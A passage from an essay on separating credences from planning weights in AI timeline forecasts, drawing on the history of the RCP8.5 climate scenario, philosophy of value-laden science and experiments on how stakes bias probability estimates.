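| Altman | In words ("probably") | Not stated | None stated | None |
| Hassabis | A range of years, no probability | Not stated | None stated | None |
| Grace and colleagues | Yes | Not stated | What is feasible | General priority of safety research |
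| Field | No | Not stated | None stated | Agreement with statements about priorities |
| Summit survey | Yes | Not stated | What is feasible, not what people adopt | More or less, by type of risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute, on AGI | Yes | Forecast of the panel's opinion | The year assumes AGI before 2100 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, on catastrophes | Yes | Not stated | Slow or rapid progress | None |
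| Karger and colleagues | Yes | Respondents saw an earlier panel's average | Slow, moderate or rapid progress | None |
| Ord, for Forethought | Yes | Explained | None stated | In words |

None of the ten sources gives a numerical planning weight, which makes Levin's DIAL distribution unusual. Conditions are much more common, mainly because survey designers need them to write clear questions. Deference is the most neglected. The survey organisers didn't ask respondents for both an independent impression and an all-things-considered view, so a median of 59 answers could reflect 59 separate judgments or a few that the other respondents had adopted.

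Ord comes closest to reporting both his credences and his decision weights. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He says the interval is so wide partly because well-informed people disagree, and giving a narrow one would mean assuming that he almost always sees more clearly than they do. He gives his hedging advice separately, but focusing "somewhat more" on short timelines could mean giving early AI 25% of one's effort or 40%.

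## The climate scenario RCP8.5 and its reading as a forecast

Climate researchers had a similar problem before AI forecasters did. In the early 2010s they adopted a scenario called RCP8.5 because it was useful to simulate, without assigning it a probability. Many scientists and journalists came to treat it as a forecast.

### Why modellers wanted an extreme case

Climate models need assumptions about future greenhouse gases. Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, recalls in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) that researchers needed a new set of assumptions in 2007 and had no time to start from scratch. They chose a few "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs, that together covered 99% of published scenarios. Climate modellers could begin their simulations at once, and other researchers would work out later what kind of society might produce each pathway.

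RCP8.5 is named for its radiative forcing in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre, which measures how far greenhouse gases shift the Earth's energy balance. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) combined a large population, slow income growth, modest technological progress and no climate policy. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, estimated that this pathway would warm the world by about 4.3°C by the end of the century.

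Part of the appeal of RCP8.5 was statistical, because each simulation mixes the effect of greenhouse gases with random variation in the weather. Averaging many runs reduces the randomness, but only in proportion to the square root of their number, and every run takes a lot of computing time. If the climate responds roughly in proportion to the forcing, one run with twice the forcing gives as clear a result as four runs of the weaker scenario. Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, quote the scenario developers' wish for "a good signal-to-noise ratio" between the highest and lowest pathways. They add that a high pathway made new results comparable with those in earlier IPCC reports.

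An extreme pathway also helps researchers find dangers that appear only in a much hotter world, such as tipping points. To describe a world 3°C or 4°C warmer, the IPCC averaged the models that got that hot. Schmidt writes that enough models did so only under SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. The likelihood of those emissions didn't matter for this purpose.

A modeller could think RCP8.5 unlikely and still spend a large share of their computing time on it, much as a researcher with a 20% credence in early AGI might base 43% of her planning on it.

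### Leaving out the probabilities

In the late 1990s, IPCC scientists debated whether to attach probabilities to their scenarios. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued that policy analysts needed probabilities to judge how serious the projected impacts were, and would otherwise have to guess. Others replied that nobody can assess likelihoods a century ahead, and that publishing probabilities would make the future look more foreseeable than it is. Pielke and Ritchie think both sides had good arguments.

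Schneider lost the argument for assigning likelihoods to scenarios. The IPCC published its 2000 scenarios without them, and the writing team emphasised four, an even number, so that nobody would mistake a middle one for the best guess. The RCPs had no likelihoods either.

RCP8.5 had no probability attached, only a position among published scenarios. According to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather's *Factcheck* (2026), an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, it was meant to sit at roughly the 90th percentile of those without climate policy. This doesn't mean there was a 10% chance of emissions that high, because published scenarios aren't a random sample of possible futures. The percentile also applies only to worlds without climate policy. Someone who read it as a 10% chance in those worlds, and thought those worlds 50% likely, should have put the overall chance of such high emissions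 at around 5%.

### From worst case to "business as usual"

In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC used "business as usual" for the path the world would follow if nobody acted to change it. American regulators similarly usually compared each proposed rule with the most likely future without it. Readers of climate research therefore expected one scenario in a set to be the default. Pielke and Ritchie blame the IPCC for making RCP8.5 the default by labelling it the only business-as-usual scenario of the four RCP scenarios. Detlef van Vuuren, a leading developer of emissions scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that the label was "incorrect" and that RCP8.5 had "never been a likely outcome".

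"Business as usual" can mean a future without climate policy or the future people should expect. RCP8.5 fitted the first meaning because it assumed no climate policy, but so did many scenarios with much lower emissions. The online guidance for the RCP database said that differences between the pathways did not directly show the effect of climate policy. A study that subtracted the damage under a lower pathway from the damage under RCP8.5 to get the benefit of climate policy ignored this guidance. In *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment* (2020), Pielke and Ritchie attributed the misuse partly to the number of disciplines that wanted scenarios for different purposes, which blurred the line between pathways for exploration and pathways for policy.

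It is hard to say how often people misused the scenario. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, wrote that a sizeable portion of recent studies of climate impacts focused on it, and that people often called it business as usual. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) found the label widespread in scientific and popular writing. A commenter on Schmidt's post claimed that thousands of papers had used RCP8.5 as a base case, but cited no count. Schmidt objects to counting mentions because the count would include papers that use the scenario properly, for instance to test an ice sheet model, along with those that present it as the expected future.

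Even the proper uses of RCP8.5 may have misled people. Someone who reads twenty studies of climate damage and finds RCP8.5 in most of them could reasonably conclude that scientists expect it to happen. Schmidt also reports that consultants and banks have used the next generation of projections as if they were predictions. AI researchers who talk mostly about early AGI can likewise give the impression that they expect it.

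### Comparing the scenario with emissions

RCP8.5 seemed more plausible when it came out in 2011. Global carbon dioxide emissions had grown by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%, while cleaner energy was still expensive in most countries. Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s. Growth then flattened, and over the past decade emissions have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the middle pathways. RCP8.5 also requires a roughly fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which two researchers called "exceptionally unlikely" in 2017.

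In *Emissions* (2020), a widely discussed *Nature* commentary, Hausfather and Peters asked people to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome and argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy. Schmidt replied in *BAU wow wow* (2020) that he would happily drop "business as usual" but that doing so was "just not very substantive".

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the scenario in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total historical emissions were within 1% of the scenario's, and that it also best matched projected emissions up to mid-century under current and stated policies. They expected it to remain useful for measuring physical risk, especially over the next few decades.

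Total emissions to date can closely match a scenario even as the gap in annual emissions grows. Suppose a scenario's emissions rise 2% a year, while real emissions rise at the same rate for ten years and then stay flat. By year 15, the real total is only 2% below the scenario's, but annual emissions are 9% below. By year 35, annual emissions are 39% below. The total is the right measure of how much carbon dioxide people have added so far, but it responds slowly when the trend changes.

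Later evidence has mostly gone against the mid-century claim. Pielke and colleagues (2022) compared scenarios with observed emissions and near-term energy projections, and found that the plausible scenarios led to 2–3°C of warming by 2100. Van Vuuren now estimates 2.5–3°C of warming on the world's present course.

There are better reasons to study high-end scenarios than to expect them. Schmidt points out that lower emissions could still produce severe warming if the climate is more sensitive than expected, or if warming makes land and oceans release more carbon. He also notes that ice sheet models failed to reproduce the melting already observed in Greenland, even when run with RCP8.5. If a model reacts too weakly, an exaggerated input may give a more realistic result. Pielke, one of the scenario's most persistent critics, wrote under Schmidt's post that extreme scenarios have many legitimate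 scientific uses.

### What replaced it

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, which sets out seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. They judged that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 had become "implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emission trends. Their new High scenario assumes that countries weaken or abandon their existing policies.

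| | Previous generation | New generation |
|---|---|---|
| Warming by 2100 across the set | 1.5–4.7°C | 1.6–3.3°C |
| Scenarios without any climate policy | Yes | No |
| Names | Type of society and forcing level | Level of emissions |
| Probabilities | None | None |

Hausfather (2026) reports in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that the top of the range had not fallen in any of the previous three generations of scenarios. The new High scenario has about half the cumulative carbon dioxide emissions of its predecessors.

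Van Vuuren and colleagues again declined to give probabilities, because calculating them takes subjective judgments that researchers don't widely share. But they were more explicit about likelihood than the RCP developers. They define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible chance of happening, and expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between. They write that the High scenario is not "business as usual" and that the Medium scenario, which extends the policies of 2025, should not count as "most likely".

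People may overlook that last warning because the new set has a middle scenario, called Medium. The IPCC's authors avoided a middle scenario in 2000. Medium leads to 2.9°C of warming, which is within van Vuuren's range for the world's present course, so treating it as a rough forecast would do less harm than treating RCP8.5 as one did.

An embargo on publishing analysis of the new scenario data ended on September 1, 2026. Three weeks later, the *New York Times* ran an opinion article by the journalist David Wallace-Wells and Hausfather that called the results "forecasts". Pielke (2026) objected in *Fool Us Once*, seeing an attempt to sneak RCP8.5 back into the debate. A simpler explanation is that newspapers ordinarily use "forecast" for any statement about the future. If so, Hausfather missed the mistake despite having spent years warning people about it.

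### RCP8.5 in American politics

President Trump's May 2025 executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), lists federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 to assess the effects of a "higher" warming scenario as an example of highly misleading uses of science. That use is close to the scenario's original purpose. The order then cites scientists' warnings against presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome, but gives no example of an agency doing so. In *What is a "Worst Case" Climate Scenario?*, Pielke (2025) doubted that the order's description met even a "bronze standard".

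The order also tells federal employees to be transparent about how likely their scenarios are. This is a sensible rule, but the new climate scenarios come without likelihoods, so employees who use them will have to estimate their own. Agencies are also told to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise pertinent. How officials interpret "pertinent" matters a lot, because engineers routinely design dams for floods that will probably never happen.

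A year later, Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC replied that it had not produced the new scenarios and did not own the old ones. The post also treated RCP8.5 as a prediction, but the scenario had no probability attached, so it isn't wrong just because emissions followed a different path. Chris Smith, who co-authored the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 but had become so because people curbed emissions.

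### Labels that stay behind

The history of RCP8.5 seems to support Schneider, since users who were given no probability supplied their own. But publishing a probability is not enough to prevent misreading, because newspapers misread the date of *AI 2027* even though its authors had given their medians.

The probabilities made the mistake easier to correct, and the AI Futures Project answered the newspapers within weeks. Climate researchers spent years disputing whether RCP8.5 was "likely", "plausible" or "business as usual", with no original probability to check these words against.

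In both cases, people could reuse the scenario without seeing the explanation. A researcher studying crop yields can download and use the RCP8.5 temperature data without reading the guidance on what the pathways mean. A journalist can write about *AI 2027* without opening the footnote on modes and medians. Both will almost certainly repeat the scenario's name, but neither name indicates how likely the scenario is, even though "2027" gives a date.

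Scenario writers could put the most important qualification in whatever people are most likely to copy. A climate data file could be called "High, if policies are rolled back", and a chart of an AI scenario could have "we think there is a 20% chance of AI arriving this fast" printed inside the image, where cropping it out would take some effort. A determined or careless reader could still leave out the qualification.

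The new climate scenario names offer a partial test of whether plain names keep people from reading scenarios as forecasts. "High" and "Medium" describe emissions, and the paper includes warnings about likelihood. If writers soon start calling Medium the expected future and High the result of inaction, the names will have helped little.

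## Whether a stated probability can be kept free of the stakes

The climate researchers who developed RCP8.5 declined to give its probability, but the conventions for AI forecasts call for one. These conventions depend on forecasters being able to keep the importance of the outcome from affecting the number. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether people can do this, and psychologists have tested parts of the question.

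### Accepting a hypothesis or giving its probability

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that doing science requires ethical judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

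Suppose that acting on a hypothesis does an amount of good B if it is true and an amount of harm C if it is false. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of the hypothesis is above C / (B + C). That threshold is 50% if the harm equals the good and 99.9% if the harm is 999 times as large. If the first case is a batch of buckles and the second a batch of a drug, a manufacturer who is 99% sure that each batch is free of defects should ship the buckles and hold back the drug.

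Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with this reasoning but concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor inoculating a child needs to be surer of the batch than a vet inoculating a pet monkey. A single verdict of safe or unsafe may therefore be wrong for one of them, but if the scientist gives both the same probability, each can decide based on their own stakes. Reporting credences separately from decision weights follows the same principle.

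Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who says the probability is 20% has also accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 20%. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses of that kind either, though he considered this one of the most serious objections to his view.

Jeffrey's answer seems right about belief, since a person can be 20% confident of something without first concluding that 20% is the correct figure. It works less well for publishing, because a forecaster must first decide when to stop investigating, how finely to round, and which event to forecast. Choosing to forecast whether AGI will arrive before 2029 rather than before 2040 reflects a view about which dates matter. That choice does little harm because readers can see what the question was, but they can't tell whether the stakes influenced the rounding.

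Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, revived Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by examining the form in which they must report their results. Suppose a forecaster's belief is vague, somewhere between 10% and 30%, and her employer's template offers only "unlikely" for under 20% and "possible" for over 20%. Neither word covers that whole range, so she may reasonably choose the one that would do less damage if it were wrong. The stakes have then affected her report but not her belief.

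### Hedging until the stakes drop out

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, replied that nobody has to make such a choice. On his reconstruction, the critics assume that advisers must accept or reject plain claims, such as "dioxins cause cancer". When the evidence is incomplete, this means choosing how much risk of error to tolerate, which no evidence can settle. Betz denied that advisers must accept or reject plain claims, because they can give a range, say that an outcome is possible, or make their conclusion conditional on an assumption. He pointed to the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which matches the kind of claim to the state of knowledge. They should give a full probability distribution where they can support one, and where they understand a process poorly they can say so.

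The philosopher Heather Douglas had already objected that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that deciding it is accurate enough is another value judgment. Betz answered that advisers can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the facts policymakers take for granted, such as the toxicity of plutonium. If scientists really are ignorant about something, the statement that they are is very well supported. A later reply, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that the IPCC's authors still have to "translate" their claims, so the guidance doesn't remove the problem.

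Betz seems right that an adviser can always hedge enough to keep the stakes out, but an AI forecast hedged that much loses most of its use. "AGI before 2029 is possible" is true whether the chance is 2% or 60%, so nobody can plan with it. A range is more useful. If a forecaster says 10–30% and a reader's leverage is three, the reader's decision weight lies between 25% and 56%. A reader who plans for the top of that range is knowingly being cautious, and the caution enters in the planning rather than the forecast, as Jeffrey wanted.

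### Poisonous apples

The stakes might change what forecasters believe without their noticing. Weber thought this happens because losses are asymmetric, so people adjust an uncertain estimate in whichever direction makes the worse mistake less likely. Someone whose colleague has meningitis does better to overestimate the risk of catching it than to ignore the first symptoms. With a cold, the two mistakes are about equally bad.

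In *Estimating the probability of negative events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) tested whether the stakes affect a stated probability. Each participant saw grids of 2,236 coloured cells that stood for apple trees in an orchard, with bad trees making up under 5%, half or over 90% of the cells. Some participants read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous, and others that they were merely sour. They all then estimated the chance that the farmer's daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose at random. Because everyone saw the same grids, any difference between the groups had to come from what they had read about the apples.

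Participants gave higher estimates for the poisonous apples in three experiments. The first had 73 people, the second repeated it exactly with 100, and the third had 227 people and used new colours and proportions. The published statistics imply average gaps of roughly 5, 3 and 3 percentage points, respectively.

Harris then tried a different story, in which a bomber low on fuel had to drop its bomb within a marked circle containing a river and either a crowded city or empty fields. Participants estimated the chance that the bomb would miss the river. The 61 participants gave about the same estimates for the city as for the fields, and so did 110 people in a second version.

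One difference between the stories is that nobody could do anything about the bomb, whereas the farmer might still keep his daughter out of the orchard. An overestimate protects someone only if a decision depends on it. To test this explanation, Harris and his colleagues gave 192 people the version with poisonous apples. Half read that the farmer could do nothing more to protect his daughter. The others read that he was considering an electric fence, which carried a small risk of hurting her, and wanted their estimate to help him decide. The second group's estimates were about 3 points higher on average, although the gap disappeared when nearly all the trees were poisonous. The first group's estimates were about the same as those for sour apples in the earlier experiments.

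A final experiment combined both factors. Participants estimated the chance that debris from a training flight would fall on land rather than in a river. The land was either a town or a wasteland. Estimates were higher for the town only when the air force was still choosing a site and had asked for the estimate. This result is weaker because the overall test for an interaction between the factors was not significant, so it rests on comparisons the researchers had planned in advance.

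These results matter for AI forecasting because leverage is a kind of control. Someone who plans for early AGI because her work could change how it goes is like the people advising on the fence, while someone who thinks nothing can be done about early AGI is more like the people watching the bomber. If the explanation is right, the people with the most leverage in a scenario are the most likely to overestimate its probability, and others also take their forecasts most seriously.

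The effect in the laboratory was about 3 points, far less than the 23 points that separate a 20% credence from a 43% decision weight. But Harris's participants spent about three minutes on a fictional orchard with all the evidence in front of them. AI forecasters work for years with evidence that is much harder to interpret, which gives the stakes more room to influence them. These experiments don't show whether the effect would grow over that time or stay at a few points.

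It is also unclear whether the participants believed their higher estimates or only reported them. Harris thought the bias was probably unconscious, and a bargaining experiment by William Bottom and Paul Paese supports this view. Pairs of people negotiated the price of a used truck, and each privately estimated the other's limit. Their estimates leaned in their own favour, even though the other side never saw them. When the negotiators later revealed their true limits, some concluded that their opponents were lying. If stakes can affect private beliefs, a forecaster can't prevent the bias just by resolving to report honestly.

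### Hopes, payments and words

Good outcomes seem to have much less effect. In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995), Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu used similar grids, attached money to the outcomes, and found that people rated good outcomes as likelier than neutral ones in only about 30% of some 1,300 judgments. Harris suspected that money was too dull a prize, so he asked participants how likely an employee was to pick a box containing either a diamond-encrusted Rolex worth £9,820 or a Rolex paperweight worth £9.99. He found no wishful thinking in that experiment or in three others with more personal stories. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017) describes a later, also unsuccessful, search for optimism caused by people's wishes.

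Some earlier experiments seemed to show that people exaggerate the chance of good outcomes, but the results have other possible explanations. In 1965, Dean Pruitt and Robert Hoge showed people 24 flashes from two lights and asked how likely it was that the next would come from light A. People gave higher probabilities when a flash from A would win them up to 50 cents, and lower ones when it would cost them money. They may have doubted that an experimenter would take money from them. Paul Slovic let participants win or lose money depending on the contents of a bag of chips, and also paid them for accurate probabilities. Some deliberately overstated the probability of the losing bags, so that the accuracy payment would make up for a loss. Kadane and Winkler later analysed this kind of distortion.

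People seem to let the stakes affect how they interpret a probability more easily when it is stated in words than in numbers, though the evidence is mixed. Elke Weber and Denis Hilton found that people read a doctor's phrase such as "a slight chance" as a higher probability when it referred to a more serious illness. Other researchers found the opposite. Harris noticed that the clearest increases came from a set of stories in which the most serious one involved deciding whether to have a flu shot that might have life-threatening side effects. When a company leader says that dangerous AI is "possible" within two years, listeners deciding what to do about it may infer a higher probability than the speaker meant.

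### Rain and severe weather

Weather forecasters learn within days whether it rained, so researchers can compare their probabilities with what happened. J. Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim's *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (2008) covers 14 months of forecasts for 42 places by the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster. Short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% matched the frequency of rain well, but those below 30% did not, and overall the channel predicted too much rain. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that it rained only about 5% of the time when the channel said 20%, but about 20% of the time when the National Weather Service did. The channel overstated low chances of rain because people resent unexpected rain and hardly notice unexpected sunshine.

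The formula for decision weights turns a 5% chance into 20% if a surprise shower matters 4.75 times as much as a surprise dry day. That weighting may have suited viewers deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but it would have misled a farmer who needed rain. Like Jeffrey's doctor and vet, the viewers and the farmer had different stakes, but the broadcaster chose one weighting for both.

The difference between the two forecasters suggests that people can keep the stakes out of a probability when they check it against results and have no customers to keep happy. This is less encouraging for AI forecasters, who will see AGI arrive at most once. They can check their forecasts on smaller questions, but good calibration there may not carry over to a question their careers depend on.

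Severe weather is also harder to forecast than rain. Experiments in the 1980s found that forecasters overestimated its probability, perhaps because people tend to overestimate the probability of anything rare. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 363 weather professionals in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam. Each participant read about a possible impact and its numerical probability, then issued a warning by clicking on a grid. The rows gave four levels of likelihood, from very low to high, and the columns gave four levels of severity. Participants who wanted to stress how bad an impact would be could choose a different column without changing the likelihood.

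In the main study, professionals in Indonesia and Vietnam gave severe impacts a higher likelihood than minor ones with the same stated probability. The 55 participants in Malaysia and the Philippines showed no reliable difference between the two. In the pilot study, participants in the Philippines had shown the effect and those in Indonesia hadn't, so the differences between countries may not mean much. In every country, participants who judged an impact more severe also tended to call it more likely.

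The effect could also persist after its cause was gone. Some participants issued one warning three days before an event and another a day before. In Indonesia and Vietnam, the final warning for identical conditions was higher if the earlier forecast had been for a severe impact. Similarly, a forecaster who plans for AGI in 2028 and then hears that it is less dangerous than she thought might keep some of the probability she had added because of the danger.

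Few participants thought they worked this way. When Liefgreen and colleagues showed them the two strategies, 17% to 32% of participants, depending on the country, chose the one that raised likelihood with severity, and 71% of participants said they would never use it for the warning in question. How often they said they used it was essentially uncorrelated (0.03) with how often they did. Asking AI forecasters whether the stakes affect their credences is therefore unlikely to settle whether they do.

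Liefgreen and colleagues argue that unbiased probabilities would be best, because people who receive a warning differ in when they should act. But they don't attribute the effect to incompetence, because a forecaster who can't fully trust a probability may sensibly err on the safer side. They add that forecasters might understate likelihood if a false red warning would be very expensive. They also acknowledge that severe impacts are rarer, so a forecaster may call a 40% chance "high" because it is unusually high for that kind of event.

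### Whether readers keep two quantities apart

The same professionals also read warnings, and they put higher numbers on a likelihood label when it came with a severe impact. They didn't correct for the inflation they had added as writers. The writer and the reader can thus each inflate the probability attached to a severe warning.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysts, has a rule meant to stop readers from confusing two other quantities: how likely an event is and how much confidence analysts have in their judgment, which depends on things like the quality of their sources. Analysts report both, but the directive forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Someone who reads "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" in a hurry may remember the word "high". The IPCC combines the two. In 2013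 it found, with medium confidence, that doubling carbon dioxide was very unlikely to eventually warm the world by more than 6°C.

Putting a probability in its own sentence may not keep readers from adjusting it. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel asked intelligence analysts and members of the public to turn statements that gave an estimate and a confidence level into numbers. A lower confidence level should widen the range around an estimate and leave its middle roughly where it was. In *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (2023), they report that the confidence level moved the estimate itself more than it changed the width of the range, for analysts as well as the public. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser had more encouraging results when they replaced "confidence" with three ideas: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions range, and how much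 new information could change the estimate. National security professionals responded differently to each.

Defining probability terms elsewhere in a report doesn't help much. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009) describes an experiment in which readers assigned numbers to the IPCC's probability terms. Their numbers differed from the official definitions even when they had the definitions available. The paper recommends printing the number next to the word.

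These studies concern confidence rather than decision weights, so they bear only indirectly on AI forecasts. Still, a reader who merges "unlikely" and "high confidence" into one judgment could presumably do the same with a 20% probability and a 43% weight in planning.

### What a direct test would look like

None of these experiments tests whether stating a planning weight alongside a probability keeps the stakes from moving the probability. Liefgreen and colleagues came closest, since their grid had a separate place for severity. Their results show that a separate place for the stakes doesn't stop them from affecting the stated probability, but can't show whether it reduces the effect, because the study had no comparison group that could report only likelihood. The AI Futures Project's record of medians can't show this either, because it doesn't include planning shares.

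A direct test would need to assign leverage at random, so that it carried no information about the event. Participants could read the same file on a real question that will resolve within months and give a first probability. Each would then spend several weeks running a fictional charity that prepares for the event. For half the participants, money spent preparing would do three times as much good if the event happened as money spent on the alternative would if it didn't. For the other half, it would do a third as much. Each week, some participants would report only a probability, some only a planning share, and some both numbers along with the leverage. At the end, everyone would give a private probability. To avoid the hedging that Slovic saw, a coin toss would decide whether the organisers paid each person for the forecast or for the charity's results.

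If p₀ is a person's first probability, p₁ the last and L the leverage, then in the absence of news

drift = [ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))] / ln L

The change in log odds divided by the log of the leverage is zero if the probability did not change and one if it moved all the way to the decision weight. With a leverage of three, a move from 20% to 43% gives a score of one, and a move from 20% to 23%, about the size of the orchard effect, gives about a sixth. News could also change the probabilities, but it should affect both halves of the group in the same way. The organisers could therefore subtract one half's average change in log odds from the other's and divide by ln 9, the difference between the logs of the two leverages.

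The test would need about 7,500 people, split between those who use the convention and those who do not, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. This assumes that the stakes move estimates by 3 points, that the convention halves this effect, and that answers vary as much as in the third orchard experiment. Adjusting for each person's first answer would reduce the number to about 2,700 if first and last answers have a correlation of 0.8. Asking each person several questions would reduce it further.

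A test on readers would be cheaper. One group would read only that a researcher puts 43% of her planning weight on AGI before 2029. Other groups would also read that her credence is 20%, with the two numbers in one sentence, in separate sentences, or with the leverage of three stated between them. A week later, everyone would say how likely she thinks AGI is before 2029. The share answering 43% in each group would show how often readers mistake the planning weight for her credence, and which layout best prevents the mistake.

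Organisers could also test the convention on people who forecast AI for a living. The Forecasting Research Institute could ask a random half of its 300 or so expert panelists for planning shares as well as probabilities. With a group that small, the experiment would detect only a large effect, and it couldn't assign leverage because the panelists already have jobs. But it would start a record that doesn't yet exist, and it might show that the convention causes some of the drift it is supposed to prevent. Harris's participants gave higher estimates when the story reminded them that a decision depended on their answer, and asking forecasters for a planning share is a similar reminder.
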